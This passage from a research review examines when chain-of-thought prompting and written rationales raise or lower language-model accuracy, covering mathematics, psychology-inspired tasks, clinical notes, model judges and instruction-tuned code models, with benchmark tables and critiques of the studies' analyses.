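If the number of dependent steps determines the gain, the gain should be large on multi-step mathematics and absent on questions that need only one step. Kurtulush preregistered this prediction and tested it on three models and five benchmarks. The benchmarks included ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that simple search programs got wrong, and HumanEval, a set of tasks that require writing short Python functions. For most questions, the limit was 32 tokens for a direct answer and 2,048 for reasoning.

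| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The best evidence comes from within GSM8K, where Kurtulush sorted the problems by how many calculations they needed. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered directly, it scored 54% on one-step problems, 18% on those with four to six steps and 7% on those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it scored above 91% in every group. Only 14 problems had seven or more steps, but the drop was already large at four to six. Written reasoning still raised scores by 60 to 65 points when the names and numbers in the problems were changed, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

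Memorisation is a bigger worry for the other tasks than for mathematics. The three models scored between 82% and 95% on ARC-Challenge when answering directly, although in 2018 no system had clearly beaten guessing. The questions have been widely available online for years. If the answers were in the models' training data, their direct scores don't show whether the questions need several steps. Scores that high also leave little room for improvement. Kurtulush accepts that the near-zero gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are therefore not a clean test of the account.

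The second half of the prediction failed. Kurtulush had expected reasoning to hurt on one-step questions, and an early draft reported large losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but these came from a scoring bug. The program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the response as the answer, so a model that discussed the options in order was recorded as answering A. The losses disappeared after the correction. Any report that reasoning hurts on multiple-choice questions needs a check for this kind of error.

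The experiment also can't separate the effect of carrying results forward from the effect of doing more computation, because a model that writes more tokens does both. Wei and colleagues found that having a model write a row of dots didn't help, which is some evidence that computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

### Tasks on which reasoning does harm

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, drew on psychology to look for tasks where chain-of-thought prompting hurts. They picked six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and tested models on them with and without chain-of-thought prompting. On three of the tasks, most of the models did worse with it.

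In one task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 65.9% to 57.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The 23-point drop within GPT-4o is a fairer figure than the paper's headline drop of 36.3 points, which compares GPT-4o answering directly with a different model, OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't turn off.

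In another task, models had to pick out a face they had already seen from five that fit the same verbal description. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower with reasoning, five of them significantly. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The last of the three shows most clearly how reasons can mislead. A model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. When it reasoned, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using only that one feature. When firmly instructed to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as with direct answers. This suggests that the model did worse because it reasoned to a plausible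 general rule and then followed it, not because writing out reasons is harmful in itself.

The parallel with people failed on the other three tasks, for reasons that Liu and colleagues trace to differences between models and people:

- People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such pairs. The human participants had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it.
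- People judge how far a tilted glass can tip better by imagining the movement than by describing it. Reasoning made no significant difference to the models, which have no bodily experience to draw on. With only 100 problems, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.
- People choose badly between apartments when too many facts overload their memory. Models can reread the facts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% on the easiest set. Llama 3.1 70B collapsed from 42% to 6% on the hardest set, largely because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

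Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with random samples of 50 drawn from 378 comparisons by Sprague's team. None of 100,000 samples had as large an average loss. Human failure is thus a useful hint about where to look for harm, even though it predicted correctly for only half of the tasks. Because Liu's team chose tasks where they expected harm, the results are little help in estimating how often it occurs in ordinary use.

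### Why there is a best length

Too much reasoning can also hurt on a task where some reasoning helps. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at a certain reasoning length across a range of models and ten logic and tracking tasks. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best length rose with difficulty in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) linked longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe. Length was probably part of the cause, because capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, though hard questions may also produce longer reasoning.

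*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a theory of why a peak exists. It treats an answer as a choice among N possibilities, which a model can make all at once or narrow down in steps. Each step is easier because it has fewer options, but it is also another chance to go wrong. If a step has m options, its error grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the model's internal representation of the text can vary. The best number of steps is then (2/d) × ln N.

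Suppose there are 64 possible answers. For a weaker model, let d be 2 and let the error of a step with m options be m%, so that choosing among 64 options goes wrong 64% of the time. For a stronger model, let d be 4 and the error be √m%. These numbers are invented, and adding up the errors of the steps slightly overstates the total error.

| Steps | Options at each step | Weaker model's error | Stronger model's error |
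|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct answer) | 64 | 64% | 8% |
| 2 | 8 | 16% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 12% | 6% |
| 6 | 2 | 12% | 8.5% |

The formula puts the best length at about four steps for the weaker model and two for the stronger one. The stronger model handles a choice among eight options well enough that splitting it further adds more risk of error than it removes. Compared with no reasoning, six steps cut the weaker model's error from 64% to 12% but slightly raise the stronger model's. A fixed instruction to reason at length can therefore go from helping to hurting as models improve, the reverse of the usual threshold. Strong models may still need long reasoning on hard problems, since the best number of steps also grows with N.

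Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When More Is Less*. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), they found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, because errors build up from step to step, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limits on the model's attention, which would also make accuracy peak and then fall. Qi's function-calling model, which made up a function when it reasoned for longer, may have passed the length at which its accuracy peaks.

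Nadgir and colleagues' theory also implies that reasoning hurts when N is small, but this doesn't necessarily apply to multiple-choice questions with few options, because the number of possible answers is a poor guide to how much work a question takes. FOLIO, a set of logic questions, allows only true, false or unknown, yet in Sprague and colleagues' runs GPT-4o scored 79.8% on it with reasoning and 62.6% without. The simple calculation above assumes that every route leads to a different answer, but in a logic problem many routes lead to the same one, and the number of dependent steps is a better guide to the work involved.

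### The same task with different models

Results for individual models contradict the claim that the task alone determines whether justifying a choice first helps. These are some of Sprague and colleagues' results, all without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | MATH, direct answer | MATH, gain | GSM8K, gain | CommonsenseQA, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% | +0.2 | +22.7 | −5.2 |
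| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | +6.3 | +49.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | +33.4 | +66.9 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.3% | +45.3 | +62.3 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | +38.1 | +37.0 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.6% | +29.2 | +33.9 | +0.8 |

The task explains why gains are near or below zero in the last column and mostly large in the two before it, but not why the gain on MATH ranges from about zero to 45 points across models. Llama 2 had as much room to improve as any model but gained almost nothing, because it could not carry out the steps. The gain shrinks again for the two strongest models in the table, partly because they already solve more of the problems directly. The first three models are about the same size, so parameter count doesn't explain the spread either.

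On some tasks, whether reasoning helps or hurts depends on the model. In one of the soft-reasoning tasks, the model decides which people in a story should do which jobs. With worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 25.6 points from reasoning and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 lost 10.4. Without the examples, Llama lost 1.6 points. Sprague and colleagues think the examples made a complicated final step clearer. If so, Llama already had the ability to benefit from reasoning, but the prompt without examples was too unclear for it to do so.

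Kurtulush's results for code also changed sign, from a loss of 28.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to a gain of 23.2 for the 32-billion-parameter one. This may be a capability threshold within one model family, but the larger model scored only 62.2% when it wrote code straight away, compared with 74.4% for the smaller one, so something other than ability may have lowered the larger model's score. The breakdown of its code results by difficulty can't be used to check this, because the direct scores there average 15.9%, the figure from before Kurtulush corrected another scoring error.

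When reasoning hurts performance, more capable models can lose more. On the letter strings, GPT-4o had picked up a pattern without putting it into words, and reasoning lowered its score by 23 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost only 2 points, but it had little to lose because it scored 53.5% without reasoning, barely above guessing.

Reasoning does not always help on symbolic tasks either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested recent models on letter operations that a one-line program can do, such as recognising palindromes. Turning on the reasoning mode made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes. It made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks where that model was already close to perfect.

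## Judgements about text: classification, clinical notes and grading answers

It rarely takes calculation to decide which topic an article belongs to, which diagnosis a hospital note supports or which of two essays is better. The model has no partial results to write down and read back, so a rationale can help only by making it read more carefully or weigh the evidence better. Sprague and colleagues found average gains of only a few points outside mathematics and logic, but a small average could include losses for weak models and gains for strong ones.

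### Four sizes of one model

Shi and colleagues report roughly that combination for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-Chat models, which they tested on five kinds of Chinese language task. They asked for either the label alone or a rationale followed by the label, without giving worked examples. The smallest model and the 1.8-billion-parameter model had the same average gain from giving a rationale, just below zero, while the largest gained almost two points. The effect varied widely between tasks.

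| Task | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +1.8 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Stance (is the writer for or against?) | +7.6 | −0.2 | +5.6 |
| Topic | −2.9 | +5.1 | +2.9 |
| Linguistics | −2.1 | +5.9 | +2.2 |
| Reading with common sense | −4.7 | −4.4 | −3.3 |
| Average | −0.05 | +1.2 | +1.84 |

Only the topic and linguistics tasks went from a loss to a gain as the model grew. The smallest model gained the most on stance, and every size lost on reading with common sense. The average changed by less than two points while individual tasks changed by up to eight, so a different choice of five tasks could easily have moved the model size at which the average switches between loss and gain, or removed the switch.

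Shi and colleagues suggest that reasoning hurts on tasks that call for long rationales. Reading comprehension with common sense fits this explanation, because it has the longest rationales of the five tasks. But topic and linguistics were the only tasks that gained from reasoning at 7 billion parameters, even though their rationales are longer than those for stance or plain reading comprehension.

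### Training improves the direct answer more

The losses were much larger after Shi and colleagues trained the models on each task. Their most successful method trained the model to produce a text's label in one example and the rationale in another, with equal weight on each. As mentioned earlier, the losses with this method were 11.5 points at the smallest size and 3.7 at the largest.

The smallest model's score rose from 24.0% to 65.5% when it gave a rationale first and to 77.0% when it answered directly, so these losses don't mean that training damaged the models' reasoning. The size of the gap also depends on the training method. Another method used the same two kinds of example but averaged over all their tokens, so the long rationales outweighed the short labels. Models trained that way lost 6.3 points at the smallest size and only 1.1 at the largest when they gave a rationale first,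 partly because their direct answers were worse.

Training on rationales still helped the smallest model, which scored 77.0% on direct answers after learning from labels and rationales, compared with 73.4% after learning from labels alone. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, the difference was under half a percentage point. A developer with a small classifier may therefore do best to train it on both labels and rationales, then have it answer directly.

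Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found a similar split between tasks in an English-language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one copy on answers alone and another on GPT-3.5's rationales followed by the answers. The copy that wrote rationales was less accurate than the answer-only copy on 11 of 18 tasks, including most of those on sentiment, paraphrase and word meaning. It was more than 40 points more accurate on each of the four mathematics datasets.

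Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The copy that wrote rationales was better calibrated on 12 of the 18 tasks. On at least five tasks, writing a rationale made the model less accurate but better calibrated. Someone who sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer might accept that trade-off.

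### Misreading the text

Shi and colleagues investigated why a rationale would turn a right answer into a wrong one. They sampled 200 cases from each of two tasks, stance and reading with common sense, in which the trained 7-billion-parameter model was right when it answered directly but wrong when it gave a rationale. Graduate-level annotators classified the mistakes as ones of understanding, logic, context or language. Most were mistakes of understanding, in which the model misread a passage and then reasoned consistently from the misreading.

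Their explanation is that a direct answer can depend on a few telling words, while a rationale tends to go through the whole text, and each additional passage is another chance to misread. Small models misread more often, so the extra reading reduces their accuracy more. In the earlier decomposition, covering more text lowers q, the share of rationales that are sound.

Shi and colleagues chose only cases where the rationale did harm, so they learned what the harm looks like, but not how often a rationale corrected a wrong answer or what those corrections had in common. The errors also come from a trained model, in which the gap between the two routes was much wider than in the original model.

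### Ninety-five models on clinical text

Hospital notes are a harder test of reading because they are long, fragmented and full of abbreviations. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares direct answers with rationale-first answers for 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing a disease, extracting events from a record, answering questions and writing summaries. The prompt for direct answers gave an output format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The rationale-first prompt included instructions to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result.

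Wu and colleagues report that 82 of the 95 models scored lower with a rationale. These included strong models: GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3 and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. Of the 13 models that gained, ten gained less than a point. Wu and colleagues also tested four models with five differently worded pairs of prompts, and the rationale lowered the score in all 20 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

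Some lost points don't reflect wrong judgements. For questions and summaries, the score counts the words that the answer shares with a reference, so a correct answer in different words loses marks. For event extraction, the model has to recover an event and all its attributes. Some responses were also unusable. In one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time when asked to reason, which implies that others fell short.

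### Do the weaker models lose most?

Wu and colleagues conclude that capable models are fairly robust and that weaker ones decline substantially. They support this with a linear fit that has an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.973. That value matches a line through just five points, the average losses of five tiers of models from strongest to weakest (5.8%, 6.7%, 7.2%, 8.6% and 9.9%). Averaging within tiers removes nearly all the variation between individual models before the line is drawn, so the high R² is less remarkable than it would be for a line fitted to all 95 models.

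The losses are also percentages of each model's direct score, which determines the model's tier and which Wu and colleagues subtract to get the gain. A 2-point loss is 5% of a score of 40 but 10% of a score of 20. Weaker models lost a larger share of their score, but not more points. The average loss was about 2.5 points in each of the top four tiers and less than 2 in the bottom one.

Even the percentage trend depends on one model in the bottom tier, BioMistral-7B, a medical model that lost 47% of its score. Without it, the tier's average loss is under 8%, smaller than that of the tier above.

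The Qwen3 results show the role of capability more clearly, because Wu and colleagues tested eight sizes of the model with its reasoning mode off and on. The "written rationale" column below shows the effect of asking for a rationale with the mode off. The last column shows the effect of switching the mode on while still asking for only the answer.

| Qwen3 parameters | Direct answer, mode off | Gain from a written rationale | Gain from the reasoning mode |
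|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 | +1.4 | +5 |
| 1.7 billion | 22 | +0.8 | +4 |
| 4 billion | 33 | −0.1 | +5 |
| 8 billion | 34 | −0.6 | +6 |
| 14 billion | 37 | −2.2 | +3 |
| 30 billion | 36 | +0.7 | +5 |
| 32 billion | 39 | −6.5 | +2 |
| 235 billion | 39 | −1.2 | +2 |

Among the six of these models that use all their parameters for every token, the gain from a written rationale fell at every step from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as the models got better at the tasks. The smallest models gained and the larger ones lost, which is the reverse of the usual threshold. The 30- and 235-billion-parameter models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, don't fit the pattern. The 30-billion model gained 0.7 points, and the 235-billion model lost much less than the 32-billion one.

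The last column shows that every size of model did better on the same 87 tasks with the reasoning mode on. So reasoning itself did not harm these models' reading of clinical text, even though asking for a written analysis lowered the scores of most of them.

Part of the harm probably comes from the way the model writes up its answer. With the reasoning mode on, the models had already reasoned before answering, so further written analysis could add little. Asking for it still lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 6.6 points, almost exactly as much as with the mode off. The extra analysis may have disturbed the required format, changed the wording of the answer or led the model to revise a correct decision, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

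This also affects the headline count, because the 95 models include reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering even when the prompt forbids an explanation. For these models, Wu and colleagues compared reasoning alone with reasoning plus a written analysis, so neither condition was strictly a direct answer.

### What bad clinical rationales have in common

Wu and colleagues sorted each of four models' responses on each task into ten equal groups by rationale length. The relative loss grew with length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model. General difficulty can't fully explain this, because although long rationales often go with hard cases, scores for direct answers on the same cases fell much less. Some cases, such as a note with several conflicting test results, may still be hard in a way that both lengthens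 the rationale and makes it worse.

They also measured how closely rationales stuck to the notes. A program extracted the medical concepts from each, and two ratios compared them:

- Overlap is the number of concepts that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Coverage is the number that appear in both, divided by the number in the note.

If a note contains ten concepts and the rationale contains eight, six of them from the note, overlap is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, and coverage is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The loss from reasoning shrank as either ratio rose. Scores without reasoning rose too, so the pattern is partly explained by cases with high overlap being easier.

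The coverage result is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' account, in which going through the whole text causes the problem, and with the length result, since a rationale that covers more of a note will usually be longer. The findings are compatible if the effect depends on the material a rationale adds. Repeating relevant facts from the note does little harm, whereas speculation makes the rationale longer and gives the model false premises to reason from. The tasks also differ, since one phrase can settle a writer's stance, while a diagnosis may depend on findings scattered across a record.

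The words in the rationales suggest where models misread the notes. After removing words copied from the note, Wu and colleagues found that rationales ending in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, while those ending in right answers contained more names of diseases and treatments.

To classify the errors, they had OpenAI's o3 review rationales for three tasks, one on predicting death in hospital and two on diagnosis. It checked for hallucination (a claim that neither the note nor medical knowledge supports), omission of important facts, and incomplete reasoning.

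| Share of rationales with | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, though this rate doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed a recurring mistake in which a model treated a patient's past condition as current, the kind of misreading Shi and colleagues describe.

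Models with fewer errors in their rationales did not lose fewer points from reasoning. GPT-4o hallucinated about a third as often as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, but it lost 3.5 points across all 87 tasks, while they lost 2.8 and 3.0. MeLLaMA-70B lost 3.0 points, although nearly all of its rationales were incomplete. The error rates come from only three tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence against the idea that these models lose points mainly because they hallucinate.

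### Models that grade other models' answers

Developers now routinely use one model to grade the answers of others, for instance to rank systems or reward a model during training. They usually prompt this judge to explain its verdict before giving it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanation makes the verdicts more consistent.

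The SAGE test suite has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and should reach the same verdict both times. SAGE counts the pairs that fail this check. A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so SAGE counts how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to form a coherent ranking. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set, while one model wrote all six in the hard set, so those are close in quality.

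Feng and colleagues obtained the direct verdict by replacing the instruction to explain with one telling the judge to output only its verdict. They left everything else nearly the same. These are the shares of pairs in the hard set on which each judge was consistent.

| Judge | Verdict only | Explanation first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 75.0% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.4% | 73.1% | −0.3 |
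| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 66.9% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.4% | 61.2% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.7% | 60.4% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.1% | 58.7% | +23.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 58.5% | +13.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 55.3% | 56.4% | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.3% | 54.0% | −4.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44.1% | 53.6% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1% | 53.3% | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 49.8% | −8.5 |
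| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 42.7% | +5.2 |

Feng and colleagues attribute this to a difference in capability. In their reading, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B need the explanation, while top judges such as DeepSeek-V3 do as well or better without it. But which judges count as weak or strong depends on whether they are ranked by their scores with explanations or without. With explanations, Qwen3-30B ranked sixth of the 13 judges and DeepSeek-V3 eleventh. DeepSeek-V3 is near the top and Qwen3-30B at the bottom only in the ranking by verdict-only scores. Since the benefit of explaining is the score with explanations minus the verdict-only score, ranking judges by the verdict-only score tends by itself to make the lower-ranked ones appear to benefit more.

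A judge's general reputation for capability doesn't predict the effect of explaining much better. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all modest models, were more consistent when they explained, but GPT-4o mini, also modest, was less consistent. Qwen3-4B barely changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B changed more than any other judge. The table does support the narrower claim that the most consistent judges changed little. But capability may not be the reason, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they answer even when the prompt forbids an explanation.

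On the easy set, explaining helped ten of the 13 judges. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, the same three that had clear losses on the hard set. So explaining seems to hurt particular models, rather than models in general on hard comparisons.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that declared every pair a tie would pass SAGE's swap test perfectly. Feng and colleagues show that judges that do badly on SAGE also make more errors against human labels, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. But these correlations compare different judges, so they don't establish that a judge that becomes more consistent when it stops giving explanations also becomes more accurate. On the hard set, human graders disagreed on a third of the pairs when different people judged the two orders.

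### Explanations that move the standard

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from pair to pair. A judge might reward detail when comparing A with B and brevity when comparing B with C. Writing a new explanation for each pair can't prevent this, and may produce a plausible reason for whichever criterion the judge happens to use.

They tested the idea by having judges write criteria once for each question and apply them to all its pairs. Inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1%, and violations of a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. Writing criteria is also a kind of reasoning before the choice, but the model can't tailor them to one pair.

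Adding more argument did not reliably help. Feng and colleagues set up debates between several copies of a model in different roles. On the easy set, debate raised Qwen3-4B's rate of inconsistent pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%. In one debate, the first speaker falsely claimed that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other speakers accepted the claim, and the group chose the worse answer. Debate did help Qwen3-30B on the hard set, where it had performed very poorly when giving only a verdict.

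Weak judges may also write reasons that don't support their own verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) rated up to 98% of explanations from GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. It also found that Qwen2.5 7B's explanations were often too general or did not match the verdict.

### How reasoning narrows a judge's scores

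A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score before it prints one, and those probabilities contain more information than the printed score. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the average scores are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, which favours A. If the judge first writes an explanation that concludes each answer is "a solid 7", the probabilities concentrate on 7 and the slight preference for A disappears.

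Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that explanations narrowed the spread of a model's judgements in all 12 comparisons they report, which cover two judges, two datasets and three ways of asking for a judgement. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its score was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

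They then checked the verdicts against human preferences. To get a direct verdict, they prompted the judge without asking for reasoning and read the probabilities of the possible scores, which leaves little room for unrequested reasoning. The table shows the gain in accuracy on RewardBench from a brief explanation, using average scores or preferences. Scoring means grading each answer separately, and ranking means naming the better of two.

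| Judge | Gain when scoring | Gain when ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −8.3 | +4.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −10.6 | +20.9 |

On the same answers, explaining first made the same small judges worse at scoring one answer at a time but better at comparing two, so no single capability threshold fits both results. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder, so written reasoning helps small judges more than the lost information hurts them. When scoring a single answer, the judges can manage without the reasoning, so the lost information matters more. GPT-4o could do both tasks without explaining, and its results changed little when it explained first.

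The effect of explaining also depends on how the evaluator reads the score. With the printed score instead of the average, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.6 points from explaining, and GPT-4o gained 1.1. Most people who use model judges read only the printed score, so they would see much less of the harm. The experiment also used only one explanation per judgement. Averaging the scores from several explanations might restore some of the spread, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

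Reasoning may also increase agreement between different judges, which is separate from how much one judge's answers vary. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five recent models with their reasoning modes on and off. With reasoning on, overall agreement between the models barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 21 disputed scenarios it rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

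### Small judges with a reasoning mode

The small judges that did worse at scoring single answers were models that wrote a short explanation on request. Models with built-in reasoning did better with it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges on RewardBench, with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points and used less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the prompt of a non-thinking judge used more than eight times the computation and helped only modestly. Judges far smaller than Llama 3.1 8B can therefore benefit from reasoning when their developer has trained them to do it, just as reasoning helped the Qwen3 models on clinical text.

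For recent judges, the amount of reasoning may hardly matter on routine grading. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a group of judges, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at their default reasoning effort and at a low setting. Across the group, accuracy was 96.5% at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one. On the ambiguous cases, where there was plenty of room to improve, it was 64.2% and 64.5%. The low setting still allows some reasoning, so judges that answered with no reasoning might have scored differently.

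## Instruction tuning and instruction-following ability

Asking a model to justify its choice adds another instruction to the prompt. The model has to write the justification, still follow the original instructions after perhaps hundreds of extra tokens, and give its choice in a format the evaluator can read. If instruction-following ability determines whether a justification helps or hurts, models that follow instructions well should do better when asked for one, and models that follow them poorly should do worse, regardless of size.

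### The same model before and after instruction tuning

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, compared base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They gave the models programming problems, including the Python tasks in HumanEval, and ran the code against its tests. In the rationale-first condition, they put the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" before the problem, and in the direct condition they added nothing. They limited each output to 512 tokens. These are the pass rates on HumanEval.

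| Model | Parameters | Direct | "Think step by step" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 1.5 billion | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 7 billion | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 14 billion | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 7 billion | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 14 billion | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |
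| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 1.3 billion | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, tuned | 1.3 billion | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 |
| CodeLlama, base | 7 billion | 31.1% | 24.4% | −6.7 |

The comment helped the base version of Qwen at 1.5 billion parameters but hurt the instruction-tuned version. The same happened on two other sets of programming problems, though the base model gained only 3 to 4 points and the tuned one lost about 3. The larger tuned models showed no statistically significant change, and DeepSeek's scores hardly changed with or without tuning. Base models do not gain from the comment in general, since CodeLlama's score fell.

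Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that a base model treats the comment as ordinary documentation, of the kind that often comes before good code, while a tuned model treats it as an instruction to explain its answer. The output lengths fit this explanation. Adding the comment raised the small tuned Qwen's average output from 227 tokens to 339, but lowered the base version's from 317 to 253. The tuned DeepSeek's output grew by only two tokens, so the request had little effect on it.

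The base model's gain probably didn't come from reasoning. Ghoshal and colleagues tried eleven different comments on half of the HumanEval problems, and all of them raised the model's score. "# Use type hints throughout" raised it from 4.9% to 22.0%, more than the 15.9% from thinking step by step. The base models' direct scores are also suspiciously low. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 15.9% of the problems before tuning and 84.1% after, and nearly half of the smallest model's direct outputs ran to the length limit without a complete block of code. Almost any comment seems to have helped these models produce a proper solution.

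The tuned model's loss is better evidence of harm, though part of it comes from the token limit. With the comment, the limit cut off 9.1% of outputs, up from 1.2%, and all the cut-off outputs failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that this explains about 5 points of the 15.2-point loss. Among the remaining outputs, the pass rate still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. Some of these outputs may have contained no code that the test program could find, because an output that ended on its own before reaching the limit did not count as cut off.

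The wording of the comment also mattered. On the half of the problems used for testing comments, the tuned model scored 47.6% when answering directly, 34.1% with "Think step by step before implementing" and 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding".

It is unclear why DeepSeek ignored the comment. Ghoshal and colleagues favor the explanation that its instruction tuning stayed closer to plain code completion, but they can't check this without the training data. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, a 2026 comparison of the same two model families, found that instruction tuning damaged DeepSeek's ability to fill in missing code more than Qwen's, which complicates that explanation.

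A model that writes reasons may still not write them as asked. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested reasoning models on instructions about the form of their text. The models followed the instructions 57.3% of the time when they applied to the response and 15.6% of the time when they applied to the reasoning.

### Meeting the original demands

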